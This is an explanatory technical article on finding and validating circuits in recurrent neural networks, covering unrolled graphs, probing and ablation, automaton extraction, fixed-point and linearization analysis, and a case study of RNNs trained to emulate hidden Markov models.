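# Finding and Validating Circuits in Recurrent Neural Networks

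## Recurrent models and what a circuit claim asserts

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at every step and carrying a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers built these networks for language and other sequential data long before the transformer, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Recurrence has also recently returned to large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces it. In a recurrent model, the description of a circuit must also include when those parts act.

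Telling whether a lamp with a single push-button is on, just from hearing the clicks, is a simple task that needs memory. Someone in the next room can do it if they keep track of one fact from click to click, but not from the latest click alone.

### Update equations

Every recurrent model has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, and $F$ is the same function at every step. In a plain recurrent network,

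$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the strength with which each neuron drives each other neuron one step later, $U$ brings in the input, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\sigma$ squashes each number into a fixed range. Neuroscience papers often start from continuous time instead. Caruso and Jarne (2023), in *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling*, write the rate of change of $h$ as $-\lambda h + \sigma(Wh + b + Ux)$, so that activity decays at rate $\lambda$ when nothing drives it. Moving forward in small time steps of length $\Delta$ turns this into

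$$h_{k+1} = (1 - \lambda\Delta)\,h_k + \Delta\,\sigma(W h_k + b + U x_k),$$

and with $\lambda = \Delta = 1$ the first term vanishes and the plain network is left.

Two neurons, wired by hand, are enough for the lamp. Let $x_t$ be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma$ return 1 for a positive number and 0 for anything else:

$$a_t = \sigma(a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5), \qquad b_t = \sigma(a_{t-1} - b_{t-1} + x_t - 1.5).$$

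The lamp is on when $a_t - b_t = 1$. Starting from (0,0), the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 take the state $(a,b)$ through (1,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), so the lamp is on for two steps and then off.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds a second vector, the cell, and three gates. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The forget gate multiplies the old cell, so a value near 1 keeps a number and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate scales the new content added to the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. A number can therefore stay in the cell for many steps without influencing anything else, and an analyst who intervenes only on the hidden state leaves it untouched.

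State-space models drop the squashing function between steps:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

In Mamba, a language model of this kind, the matrices depend on the current input, but the update is still linear in the state. If $h_0 = 0$, the state is therefore an exact sum of terms, one for each past input to the layer. After three steps, for example, it is $A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$. The state of a plain network can't be split this way, because $\sigma$ mixes the contributions at every step.

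Looped transformers recur over depth instead of time. Before producing a token, they send the input through the same block of layers several times, whereas an ordinary transformer uses a stack of different layers. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $x^{(t)} = f(x^{(t-1)} + \tau_t)$, where $x$ holds the vectors at all positions in the text, $f$ is the block, $t$ counts passes through it, and $\tau_t$ is a learned vector that marks the pass. The paper's four-layer block, run eight times, performs as many layer evaluations as a 32-layer stack, but has 3.22 million parameters instead of 25.72 million. Some designs also feed the original input back in at every pass, which *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls input injection. These designs fit the general form above with the input held constant.

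### The unrolled graph

In a wiring diagram of the lamp network, $a$ feeds $b$ and $b$ feeds $a$, so cause and effect run in a loop. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the standard definition of a circuit as a subgraph of a directed graph without cycles, which rules out such loops.

Unrolling a recurrent network removes its loops. The unrolled diagram has one column per step, from left to right, and each column contains a copy of every neuron, with that step's input below it. Every recurrent connection runs from one column to the next, so all arrows between columns point forward in time. Over four steps, the lamp network becomes eight neuron copies with twelve connections between them. A network of 64 neurons over 100 steps becomes 6,400 copies with 405,504 connections, which share only 4,096 recurrent weights. For a looped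 transformer, each column is one pass through the block, so two layers looped eight times give sixteen "virtual layers," as Blayney and colleagues call them.

"Neuron $b$" is not a node in this graph. "Neuron $b$ at step 3" is.

Researchers mostly use three tools to study the graph. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. On the lamp network, a probe for "on" would learn something like $a - b$. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Zeroing $b$ at step 3 of the run above makes the lamp wrongly read "on" from that step onward. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. For example, if we copy the state (0,0) from a donor run with no clicks into the original run at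 step 2, and the inputs 1, 0 follow, the network ends at "on", which is correct given the donor's history.

### Why recurrence makes circuits hard to find

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so editing one weight alters the whole run. Shared weights do not necessarily mean a repeated operation, however. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using a two-layer block, looped six times, that follows arrows from node to node in a graph. They froze the block and trained a linear map to adjust the state entering one extra loop. With one such map, the loop advanced by one node in 99.6% of cases on unseen graphs, compared with 48.2% without it. With another map, the same frozen loop advanced by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. These results show only that the block can perform both operations when its input is adjusted. But readouts from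 runs without a map also varied. Within a single model, some walks moved mainly one node per loop and others mainly two.

A part can also matter only briefly. In the lamp run, $b$ is active at one step out of four, and zeroing it at any other step changes nothing. This can't be inferred from its average activity, 0.25. Timing matters in trained networks too. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* describes networks trained to hold a value and flip it under context-dependent rules. When the context switched, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reconfigured, which an analysis pooled over time would miss.

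A recurrent model can also repair an ablation at a later step, which can hide the ablated component's role. Suppose a researcher ablates $a$ at step 2 by setting it to its average over the run, 0.75. At step 3 the threshold restores it to 1 and the final answer is correct, so $a$ at step 2 looks irrelevant. But setting it to 0 instead makes the answer wrong. Larger systems can take much longer to recover. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, a 2026 study of a grid of cells that update repeatedly, found that local damage pushed the whole system far from its resting state, and the system drifted back over hundreds of steps.

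Transformers without any loop also compensate, through backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a method that identifies these backups with a score of about 0.94 out of 1 when researchers remove the true circuit, but only 0.40 when they remove other components that do equal damage. So the compensation depends on which components are removed, and general disturbance does not explain it. Whether this counts as "repair" is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, from one true-or-false task, that ablation passively releases a coupling already in the weights. Under both accounts, a small ablation effect does not show that the removed part was idle. In a recurrent model, compensation has more steps in which to happen.

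### Five claims of increasing strength

Papers use "the network does X" for quite different assertions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that moved from asking whether a property is encoded, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to which algorithm connects input and output. Recurrent models need a finer scale, because the time at which a part acts belongs to the claim and because retraining can change the answer. For the lamp network, the claims would be:

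1. Information is present: the state reveals whether the lamp is on.
2. The model uses it: the answer depends on that information.
3. Named parts at named times produce the behaviour: $a$ and $b$ do it, with $b$ active only at a click that turns the lamp off.
4. Those parts carry out a stated algorithm: each click flips one stored bit.
5. The same account holds for new inputs and newly trained networks: longer click sequences, and other networks trained on the lamp task.

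A probe has to beat a control to show that information is present in a network. Sesodia and colleagues trained models to start at one node of a 16-node cycle, follow a given number of arrows, and report the final node. Every intermediate node is known, so the researchers could fit a probe for each one after every layer and subtract the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. For four-arrow questions in the looped model, the nodes became readable in order, a few layers apart, with the final answer readable by layer 16. This doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes read. Suppose the lamp network had a third neuron that copied the lamp's status and sent no output to anything else. A probe on that neuron would score perfectly, but deleting the neuron would change no answer.

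Researchers can test whether a model uses information by altering it and observing the output. Amnesic probing erases the direction in the state that the probe reads. Worse performance afterwards suggests that the model used the information, though the erasure may have damaged something else. If performance holds up, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still be using a redundant copy. Swapping in information from another prompt is a more specific test, because the output should change to a particular new answer if the model uses that information. Sesodia's group replaced the looped model's state partway through with the state from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different starting node, then let the remaining passes finish. Using an untrained model as the control, they conclude that the model relies on the intermediate nodes.

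A claim that names a circuit's parts and times is usually held to two standards, necessity (the behaviour fails without the circuit) and sufficiency (the circuit still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated). According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. In a recurrent model, the times need testing as well as the parts. Ablating $b$ through the whole run would show only that it matters at some step, so showing that it matters at step 3 requires ablating it one step at a time.

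A claim that a model uses a particular algorithm should predict something that a rival algorithm would get wrong. Correct answers often can't distinguish the two. On a 16-node cycle, for example, twelve steps forward and four steps back reach the same node, so Sesodia and colleagues had to check separately that one of their models steps forward. Wu and colleagues found a more demanding test. An attention head, the transformer component that moves information between positions, has a pattern, which determines where it reads, and values, which are the information it reads there. Suppose one run follows the arrow from C to D, while in a second run C points to E and the correct answer is B. If the head looks up the current node's successor, copying only the first run's pattern into the second should produce E, which neither run gave on its own. This happened in 77.8% of cases. Copying the head's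 whole output should produce D, which happened in 80.9%. These results are hard to explain without something like a lookup, although roughly a fifth of cases gave other answers.

There can be strong evidence that a network uses a representation but only weak evidence for the algorithm it runs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that changing a game-playing network's apparent plan for the boxes changed where the boxes later went, but found very limited evidence that the network searches among plans. A circuit's components can also be less certain than its algorithm, because discovery methods can return structurally different circuits that implement the same computation (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

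A claim that a circuit is general needs testing on both new inputs and new training runs, and passing one test does not imply passing the other. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit found for a behaviour. Across training runs, success on a task is not enough to infer the mechanism. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, trained at a lower learning rate, solved the cycle task in four of five runs, but on four-arrow questions no node past the start was readable in its first 25 layers, and all of them appeared between layers 26 and 30. Even within recurrent networks, *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) describes two distinct mechanisms for short-term memory.

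### Reading finite-state machines out of networks

Researchers were making algorithm claims about recurrent networks by the early 1990s. A finite-state machine has a limited list of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and input symbol. The lamp is a finite-state machine with two states. If a network has learned to recognise the strings that such a machine accepts, researchers may be able to recover the machine from the network. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated one method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, and Giles, Miller and colleagues demonstrated another in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

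The Giles procedure divides each neuron's range into $q$ equal parts, so the lamp network's two neurons give four regions when $q = 2$. Starting from the region that contains the initial state, the procedure feeds in each symbol and records which region comes next. The lamp network visits only (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Both (0,0) and (1,1) mean "off", and both stay off without a click and go to (1,0) with one, so a standard minimisation step merges them and leaves the correct two-state machine.

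Giles and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated ten-state machine that they had not looked at, training on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Different values of $q$ gave different machines, many with over 100 states, so they chose the small one that recurred most often across settings and networks. This machine was correct and misclassified none of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, whereas the trained networks misclassified a small number, usually under 1%. Giles and colleagues counted this as a success, which it is for learning a grammar, but it is a discrepancy if the machine is meant to describe the network, because the machine does not reproduce the network's errors.

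In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected to the whole approach. In a three-neuron example, a thousand states that began within 0.01 of one another gave different outputs by the seventh step and had spread across the network's full range by the fiftieth. No fixed division into regions, however fine, gives such a system a reliable transition table. Kolen also showed that the observer's choice of regions can determine the kind of machine extracted. A point rotating around a circle yields one class of formal language when the circle is divided into two regions and a more complex class when it is divided into three.

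Later methods address part of this. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) presents a method that works on LSTMs and makes no assumptions about how the network's state is laid out. It measures how often the extracted automaton agrees with the network, which is generally over 99% of the time where a small automaton exists. Kolen's worry also seems to apply less to some trained networks than to others. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found that continuing to train a network after it performs perfectly compresses its states and makes the automaton easier to extract.

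## Describing how the hidden state moves: fixed points and linearization

An automaton describes a network as a set of separate states. This suits networks that recognise strings, but many networks store something that varies continuously, such as how favourable a review has been so far. Researchers usually treat these networks as dynamical systems. They look for fixed points, where the hidden state would stop changing, and then work out how it moves nearby.

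A resting state of this kind is a fixed point, which means the update rule maps it to itself while the input stays constant. Very close to a fixed point, most networks behave almost like linear systems, which can be solved exactly.

### A one-unit memory

Take a network with a single neuron,

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, three states satisfy $h = \tanh(2h)$: zero, and about ±0.957. The slope of the update at each one, $2(1-h^2)$, determines what happens to nearby states. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to a sixth of its size at every step and the state returns. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles. The neuron can therefore store one bit in its two stable points, and the unstable point is the boundary between them.

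A one-step pulse flips the bit from −0.957 only if it pushes the state past zero. The state after a pulse of size $x$ is $\tanh(-1.915 + x)$, which is positive only if $x$ exceeds 1.915. A pulse of 2 leaves the state at 0.085, and without further input it then climbs through 0.168, 0.324, 0.570 and 0.815 towards 0.957. A pulse of 1.9 leaves it at −0.015, and it falls back towards −0.957.

Weaker pulses can flip the bit if they last longer. An input of 0.6 flips it after 12 steps. An input of 0.5 never does, because with that input the neuron still has a stable state near −0.80 and stays there until the input ends. The negative stable state disappears once the input exceeds about 0.533.

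### The procedure

For a network with hundreds of neurons, the analysis goes as follows.

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record the hidden state at every step. For an LSTM, the recorded state has to include the cell.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most, and plot the states along the first two or three. The plot is only for looking at. The later steps use the full state.
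3. Choose an input $x$ to hold constant and search for states that minimise $q(h) = \tfrac12\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2$, half the squared distance the state would move in one step. Start from many recorded states, since each search ends at one nearby minimum. Keep the results whose $q$ is below a cutoff, and merge duplicates.
4. At each point, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix saying how a small change in each number of the state alters each number of the next state.
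5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $J$.

Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced the search in step 3 in *Opening the Black Box*. Running a network until its state stops changing is easier, but it only finds stable points. For example, the one-unit memory would never settle at 0, although $q$ is zero there. For networks of piecewise-linear neurons, *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) solves for the fixed point directly in each region where the update is linear, instead of searching. Under mild conditions there is at most one per region, and a solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies inside the region it was solved for.

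An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that the update stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor per step. (In the equations for continuous time given earlier, the same letter stood for a decay rate.) After $k$ steps, a displacement along that direction has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|},$$

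the number of steps in which a displacement falls to about 37% of its size. For $\lambda = 0.98$ this is about 49 steps, and for $\lambda = 0.999$ about 1,000. A complex eigenvalue means that the state spirals around the fixed point.

A network can have a short time constant and still hold a memory for a long time. At the stable points of the one-unit memory, the time constant is only 0.56 steps, yet the neuron keeps its bit indefinitely. The time constant measures how long a small displacement from a fixed point lasts, so it equals the memory's lifetime only when the network stores information as such a displacement.

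Papers that use continuous time also report eigenvalues on a different scale, where 0 rather than 1 means that a displacement persists. If the simulation uses the rule given earlier with steps of length $\Delta$, a continuous-time eigenvalue $\mu$ becomes $1 + \Delta\mu$. Caruso and Jarne prove that, under this rule, linearizing before or after discretizing gives the same result. Large steps can still destabilize a stable point. With $\mu = -3$ and $\Delta = 1$, the new eigenvalue is −2, so a displacement that decays in continuous time instead doubles and changes sign at every step.

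### Storing three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was mostly zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two, so the network had to store eight memories.

Searches from 600 recorded states, with the input held at zero, found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles that attract the state along 999 directions and repel it along one. A state near one of these saddles ends up in one memory or another, depending on which side it leaves from. These saddles play the same role as 0 in the one-unit memory. The last two points had four unstable directions each, and Sussillo and Barak found no obvious use for them.

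To test whether the network switches memories by way of a saddle, they took one transition and gradually raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle until it crossed over to the new memory. This is good evidence for that saddle's role in that transition, since a boundary somewhere else would have produced different paths.

### Selecting an input by context

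Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied monkeys that judged either the direction or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. They also trained a network on an analogous task. Its inputs were a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and a context signal, and its output was a choice of +1 or −1.

They searched for fixed points separately in each context, with the motion and colour inputs switched off. In each context, the points lay approximately along a line with an attractor at each end, one per choice. At points along the line, one eigenvalue was close to zero on the continuous-time scale, and perturbations in all other directions decayed quickly. The state could therefore rest almost anywhere on the line, and its position recorded the evidence so far. This structure is called a line attractor.

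Motion counted in one context and not in the other because the state relaxed back to the line differently after a motion pulse. The pulse itself pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts.

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let the first be the position along the line, and suppose that a motion pulse displaces the state by (0.5, 1) and a colour pulse by (0.5, −1). Both move it 0.5 along the line. In the motion context, let

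$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one step, the motion displacement is (1, 0) and the colour displacement is (0, 0). The network has doubled the effect of motion and erased the effect of colour. Changing 0.5 to −0.5 in the matrix swaps these results, as the colour context requires.

In general, if the persistent direction is $r$, a displacement $\delta$ ends up as $r(\ell \cdot \delta)$, where $\ell$ is the matching left eigenvector of $J$, scaled so that $\ell \cdot r = 1$. In the example, $r$ is (1, 0) and $\ell$ is (1, 0.5). Mante and colleagues call $\ell$ the selection vector. In their network, this vector pointed towards the relevant input in each context and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one. They also started the full network at its fixed points, gave it brief pulses, and found that the linear approximation predicted well how the state then relaxed.

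*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Mante co-authored, interprets the line differently. It examined a 100-neuron network on the same task. With the sensory inputs off, the slow points lay on a path leading gradually into a stable fixed point. With the inputs on, the network had two stable points, one per choice, and an unstable point that formed a boundary between them. The input moved this boundary, and the choice depended on which side of it the state began. For one input strength, the input's direct push along the path was toward the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly. Both accounts reduce the decision to movement along one dimension, but they differ on what the input does there. An analysis with the sensory inputs off could not have found the moving boundary.

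### Counting good and bad words

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in the LSTM's states, far more than in an untrained network. With zero input, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that lined up with the output weights.

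The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two of around 100. The average review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest direction keeps roughly 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two keep 17%. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the network mostly counts good and bad words. Networks with other architectures showed much the same structure. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how this generalises to tasks with more classes. The line becomes a triangle with three classes and an $(N-1)$-dimensional shape with $N$ classes.

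When Maheswaranathan and colleagues supplied the true previous state and linearized around the nearest fixed point, the linear approximation's prediction of the next state was off by about 10%. Over many steps the errors built up, the approximation's trajectory diverged from the network's, and the linearized network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. So a linear mechanism is good enough for most of the task, but the one computed from the Jacobians did not accurately reproduce the network.

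Counting also ignores word order, and the LSTM scored 95.05%, while a model that only counts words scored 93.37%. Something other than counting must account for the gap, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, followed up with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. They again found a line attractor, along with other directions in which activity decayed over the span of each modifier. The first analysis looked only at the slowest direction, so it would have missed these.

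### Choices that change the answer

The fixed points of a network depend on the input held constant during the search. The one-unit memory has three fixed points with an input of 0 but only one, at about 0.989, with an input of 0.6. Sussillo and Barak held the input at zero for the three-bit task because its pulses were brief and they wanted to know what the network did between them. They also studied a network that produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. For this network, they ran the search with each of the 51 possible inputs and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. None of these points existed without the input. At each one, the unstable eigenvalues closely predicted the oscillation's frequency.

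So it makes sense to hold constant whatever input really is constant during the behaviour being studied. Text has no obvious constant input, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues used zero and checked that the average word vector gave the same results. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) found that noise can also shift a network's fixed points, so a search that leaves out noise may find points that the running network does not have.

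A search can also stop at a state that is not a fixed point. With the input of the one-unit memory held at 0.6, a search that starts from −0.957 ends near −0.74, where $q$ has a minimum of about 0.00056. Under a cutoff of 0.001, this state counts as a slow point, although the hidden state moves by 0.034 per step there and soon leaves for the positive side. The slope there is exactly 1, which implies an infinite time constant, so an analyst might mistake the state for a perfect memory. The same mistake is possible in any network, because away from a fixed point the gradient of $q$ can vanish only where $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Such states, which Sussillo and Barak call ghosts, don't store anything for long, but they can still be informative because they often funnel many trajectories into one path.

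A row of slow points can mislead in the same way. Mante and colleagues trained another network with an added urgency signal, which pushes the decision towards one choice as time passes. Its slow points lay on a curve, as in a line attractor, but the state drifted steadily along the curve to a single stable point. Marraffa and colleagues similarly studied a 256-neuron network thought to store an angle on a ring of fixed points. They found slow paths joining an unstable point to a stable one, so the network would lose the angle over a long enough delay.

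There is no standard cutoff for $q$. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used $10^{-10}$, while *JEDI* (2026) used $10^{-15}$ for a trained network and $10^{-9}$ for a model of brain recordings. These numbers aren't directly comparable because some papers leave out the factor ½ and others divide by the number of neurons. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) computed eigenvalues at the slowest 100 of about 1,000 candidates, which gives 100 points even for a network that never slows down.

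$q$ is more informative when converted into a speed and compared with the length of a trial. With the definition used here, $q = 10^{-8}$ means the state moves about 0.00014 per step, or 0.014 over 100 steps at that speed. Sussillo and Barak made this kind of comparison for a network that averaged the last two pulses it had received. They ran the network for 1,000 seconds to see the drift across the two-dimensional sheet formed by its slow points. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the sheet was stable enough for the task.

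Linear approximations fail for large inputs and over long runs. Linearizing the one-unit memory around 0.957 predicts that a pulse of −2 will move the state to 0.79, but the state actually moves to −0.085 and the bit flips. Over long runs, small errors compound. If the true eigenvalue is 1 and the estimate is 0.99, the error is 1% after one step, but after 175 steps the approximation has lost 83% of the signal. Switching to the linearization around the nearest slow point at every step helps only partly. Sussillo and Barak did this for the averaging network with 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into its new place.

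The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that linearization preserves the qualitative behaviour near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has magnitude 1, and a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out this theoretical limitation in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, but add that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

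Finally, PCA ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, which may be only weakly related to their effect on the output. Suppose the state varies with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and the output weights are 0.1 and 4. The second direction has 1/400 of the variance but twice the effect on the output. In the three-bit network, the input pulses lay outside the first three principal components, so Sussillo and Barak had to add the input direction to their plot to show how a pulse moved the state past the saddle.

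### Training a linear model alongside the network

Smith and colleagues tried to solve two of these problems together: knowing which fixed point to linearize around, and the build-up of errors. They train the recurrent network at the same time as a linear model with its own state $a_t$. At each step a small additional network $E$ picks a point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$ to linearize around, and the model computes

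$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{in}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*).$$

Here $J$ and $J_{\text{in}}$ are the recurrent network's own Jacobians with respect to the state and the input, and $x^*$ is the input held constant. Training penalises either model's mistakes on the task, any gap between $a_t$ and the recurrent network's state, and any movement of the recurrent network at $e_t$. The last penalty makes each $e_t$ an approximate fixed point.

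On a three-bit memory task, ordinary linearization of a separately trained network had a mean relative error of 0.290, even though it received the true previous state at every step. The co-trained linear model ran through whole trials without receiving the true state at each step, and its error was 0.036. On context-dependent integration, the errors were 0.385 for ordinary linearization and 0.009 for the co-trained model.

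However, co-training can change the mechanism. On the three-bit task, the ordinary network had stable points with saddles between them, like Sussillo and Barak's. The co-trained network instead relied on eight points that were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, even when co-training started from a trained ordinary network's weights. On the integration task, the solution barely changed. Co-training is therefore a good way to build a network that is easier to explain, but it is safe for explaining an existing network only if a separate search shows that the fixed points have not changed.

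### What the analysis supports before any intervention

On the five-part scale from the previous section, fixed points and eigenvalues support the first claim, that information is present, and provide a detailed hypothesis for the fourth, the algorithm. They go further than a probe because they come from the network's own update rule and predict how long the state will keep a piece of information and how the state will respond to a small perturbation. An analyst who has found a line attractor from the Jacobians can predict that moving the state along the line should change the answer, and that moving it along a fast-decaying direction should soon have no effect.

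Fixed points and linearization do not establish that the network uses the structure they describe. Two of the fixed points in the three-bit network had no apparent function, and some networks have a single fixed point that does not explain their behaviour. The analysis also does not identify the neurons responsible, since an eigenvector usually involves many of them. The pulse experiments of Sussillo and Barak and of Mante and colleagues are stronger evidence because they changed the network's input and tracked where the hidden state went. Neither experiment replaced the state partway through a trial to test whether the output changed to match.

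The gap is wider when researchers infer dynamics from recordings alone. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to the monkeys' brain activity and found two that performed equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one model, as in the trained network, and slightly changed the inputs in the other.

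## Tracing a behaviour to neurons and connections

Researchers can sometimes explain the hidden state's movement in terms of single neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) traced one behaviour to six neurons and the connections that drive them, then silenced those neurons to see whether the behaviour stopped. Their networks had to switch at random between kinds of output, and searching for fixed points is a poor guide to that behaviour.

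### A task with random answers

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. Neuroscientists fit such models to natural behaviour to divide it into recurring motifs.

The simplest model in the study has two states. State 1 emits symbol 1 in 99% of steps, state 2 emits symbol 3 in 99% of steps, and both emit symbol 2 in the remaining 1%. The chance of changing state is 5% at every step, regardless of how long the model has been in its current state. The output typically alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 3s, with an occasional 2. Runs average about 20 steps, but their lengths vary widely.

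Torre and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks to produce such sequences. The networks they analysed had 150 hidden units and 100 inputs:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad y_t = A h_t.$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The inputs $x_t$ are fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The three numbers in $y_t$, called logits, set the probabilities of the three symbols, and the network outputs a symbol drawn at random from those probabilities. The drawn symbol never feeds back into the hidden state. So the random draw can produce a stray 2, but a long run of 1s requires the hidden state to stay where the first logit is large. Only the input noise can make the timing of a switch random.

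Torre and colleagues trained the network with the Sinkhorn divergence, which compares a batch of generated sequences with a batch of targets. Comparing each output with a target step by step would not work, because two correct random sequences disagree at many steps. The Sinkhorn divergence instead matches similar sequences across the two batches and measures the distance that remains. If half the targets were all 1s and half all 3s, a network producing the same mixture would score perfectly, whatever order the sequences came in. The matching is soft, meaning that one sequence can be matched to several others, and this makes the loss differentiable. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) introduced this kind of loss, with an entropy penalty that controls the softness. Shrinking the penalty to zero recovers exact matching.

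### One fixed point, two slow regions

One hypothesis is that the network has one attractor per hidden state and noise occasionally moves it from one to another. Neuroscientists often interpret brain recordings this way. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* interprets the hidden Markov states found in a rat's motor cortex as attractors, and *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes activity patterns that last for a random time and then quickly change to others.

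When Torre and colleagues switched off the input and started the network from random hidden states, every trajectory fell to the same fixed point. With the noise on, the state travelled around a closed orbit in one direction. It moved slowly through two regions, one where symbol 1 was likely and one where symbol 3 was, and quickly between them. An analyst who looked only at the fixed point would conclude that the network has a single resting state and no way to remember which symbol it is producing.

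Holding the input at its average does not help, because the average is zero and ReLU responds differently to upward and downward fluctuations. Take a neuron whose total drive averages −1. Without noise, its output is 0. With noise of standard deviation 1, the drive sometimes rises above zero and the average output is 0.08. With noise of standard deviation 2, it is 0.40. The noise therefore changes the network's average behaviour as well as adding scatter around it. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* reports that networks trained with enough noise inside the activation function often performed best at about the noise level used in training, and worse with none, whereas networks trained with noise outside the function performed best without it. Torre's noise enters inside the function, so removing it for analysis produces a different system from the one that learned the task.

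The orbit also formed during training as the loss, which had levelled off, dropped a second time. The network at first had only the fixed point, then went through a brief unstable phase, and then settled into the orbit. Torre and colleagues saw the same sequence for all the hidden Markov models they used.

However, the single fixed point may simply follow from the network's architecture. The update equation in the paper has no constant offset. In a ReLU network without one, doubling the hidden state and the input also doubles the next hidden state. If a nonzero state were a fixed point with no input, twice that state and half of it would be fixed points too. The network therefore could not have two separate attractors, and only zero could be an isolated fixed point, whatever the network had learned.

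By the same argument, doubling the standard deviation of the noise would double the size of the orbit and leave the timing of every switch unchanged. Torre and colleagues report that the orbit's radius grows linearly with the noise variance, which would mean the same doubling makes the orbit four times as large. They also attribute the switching period partly to that variance. Neither statement fits a network with no offset. Either the trained networks had offsets that the equation leaves out, or these descriptions are inexact. The code is public, so anyone building on the result can check which is the case.

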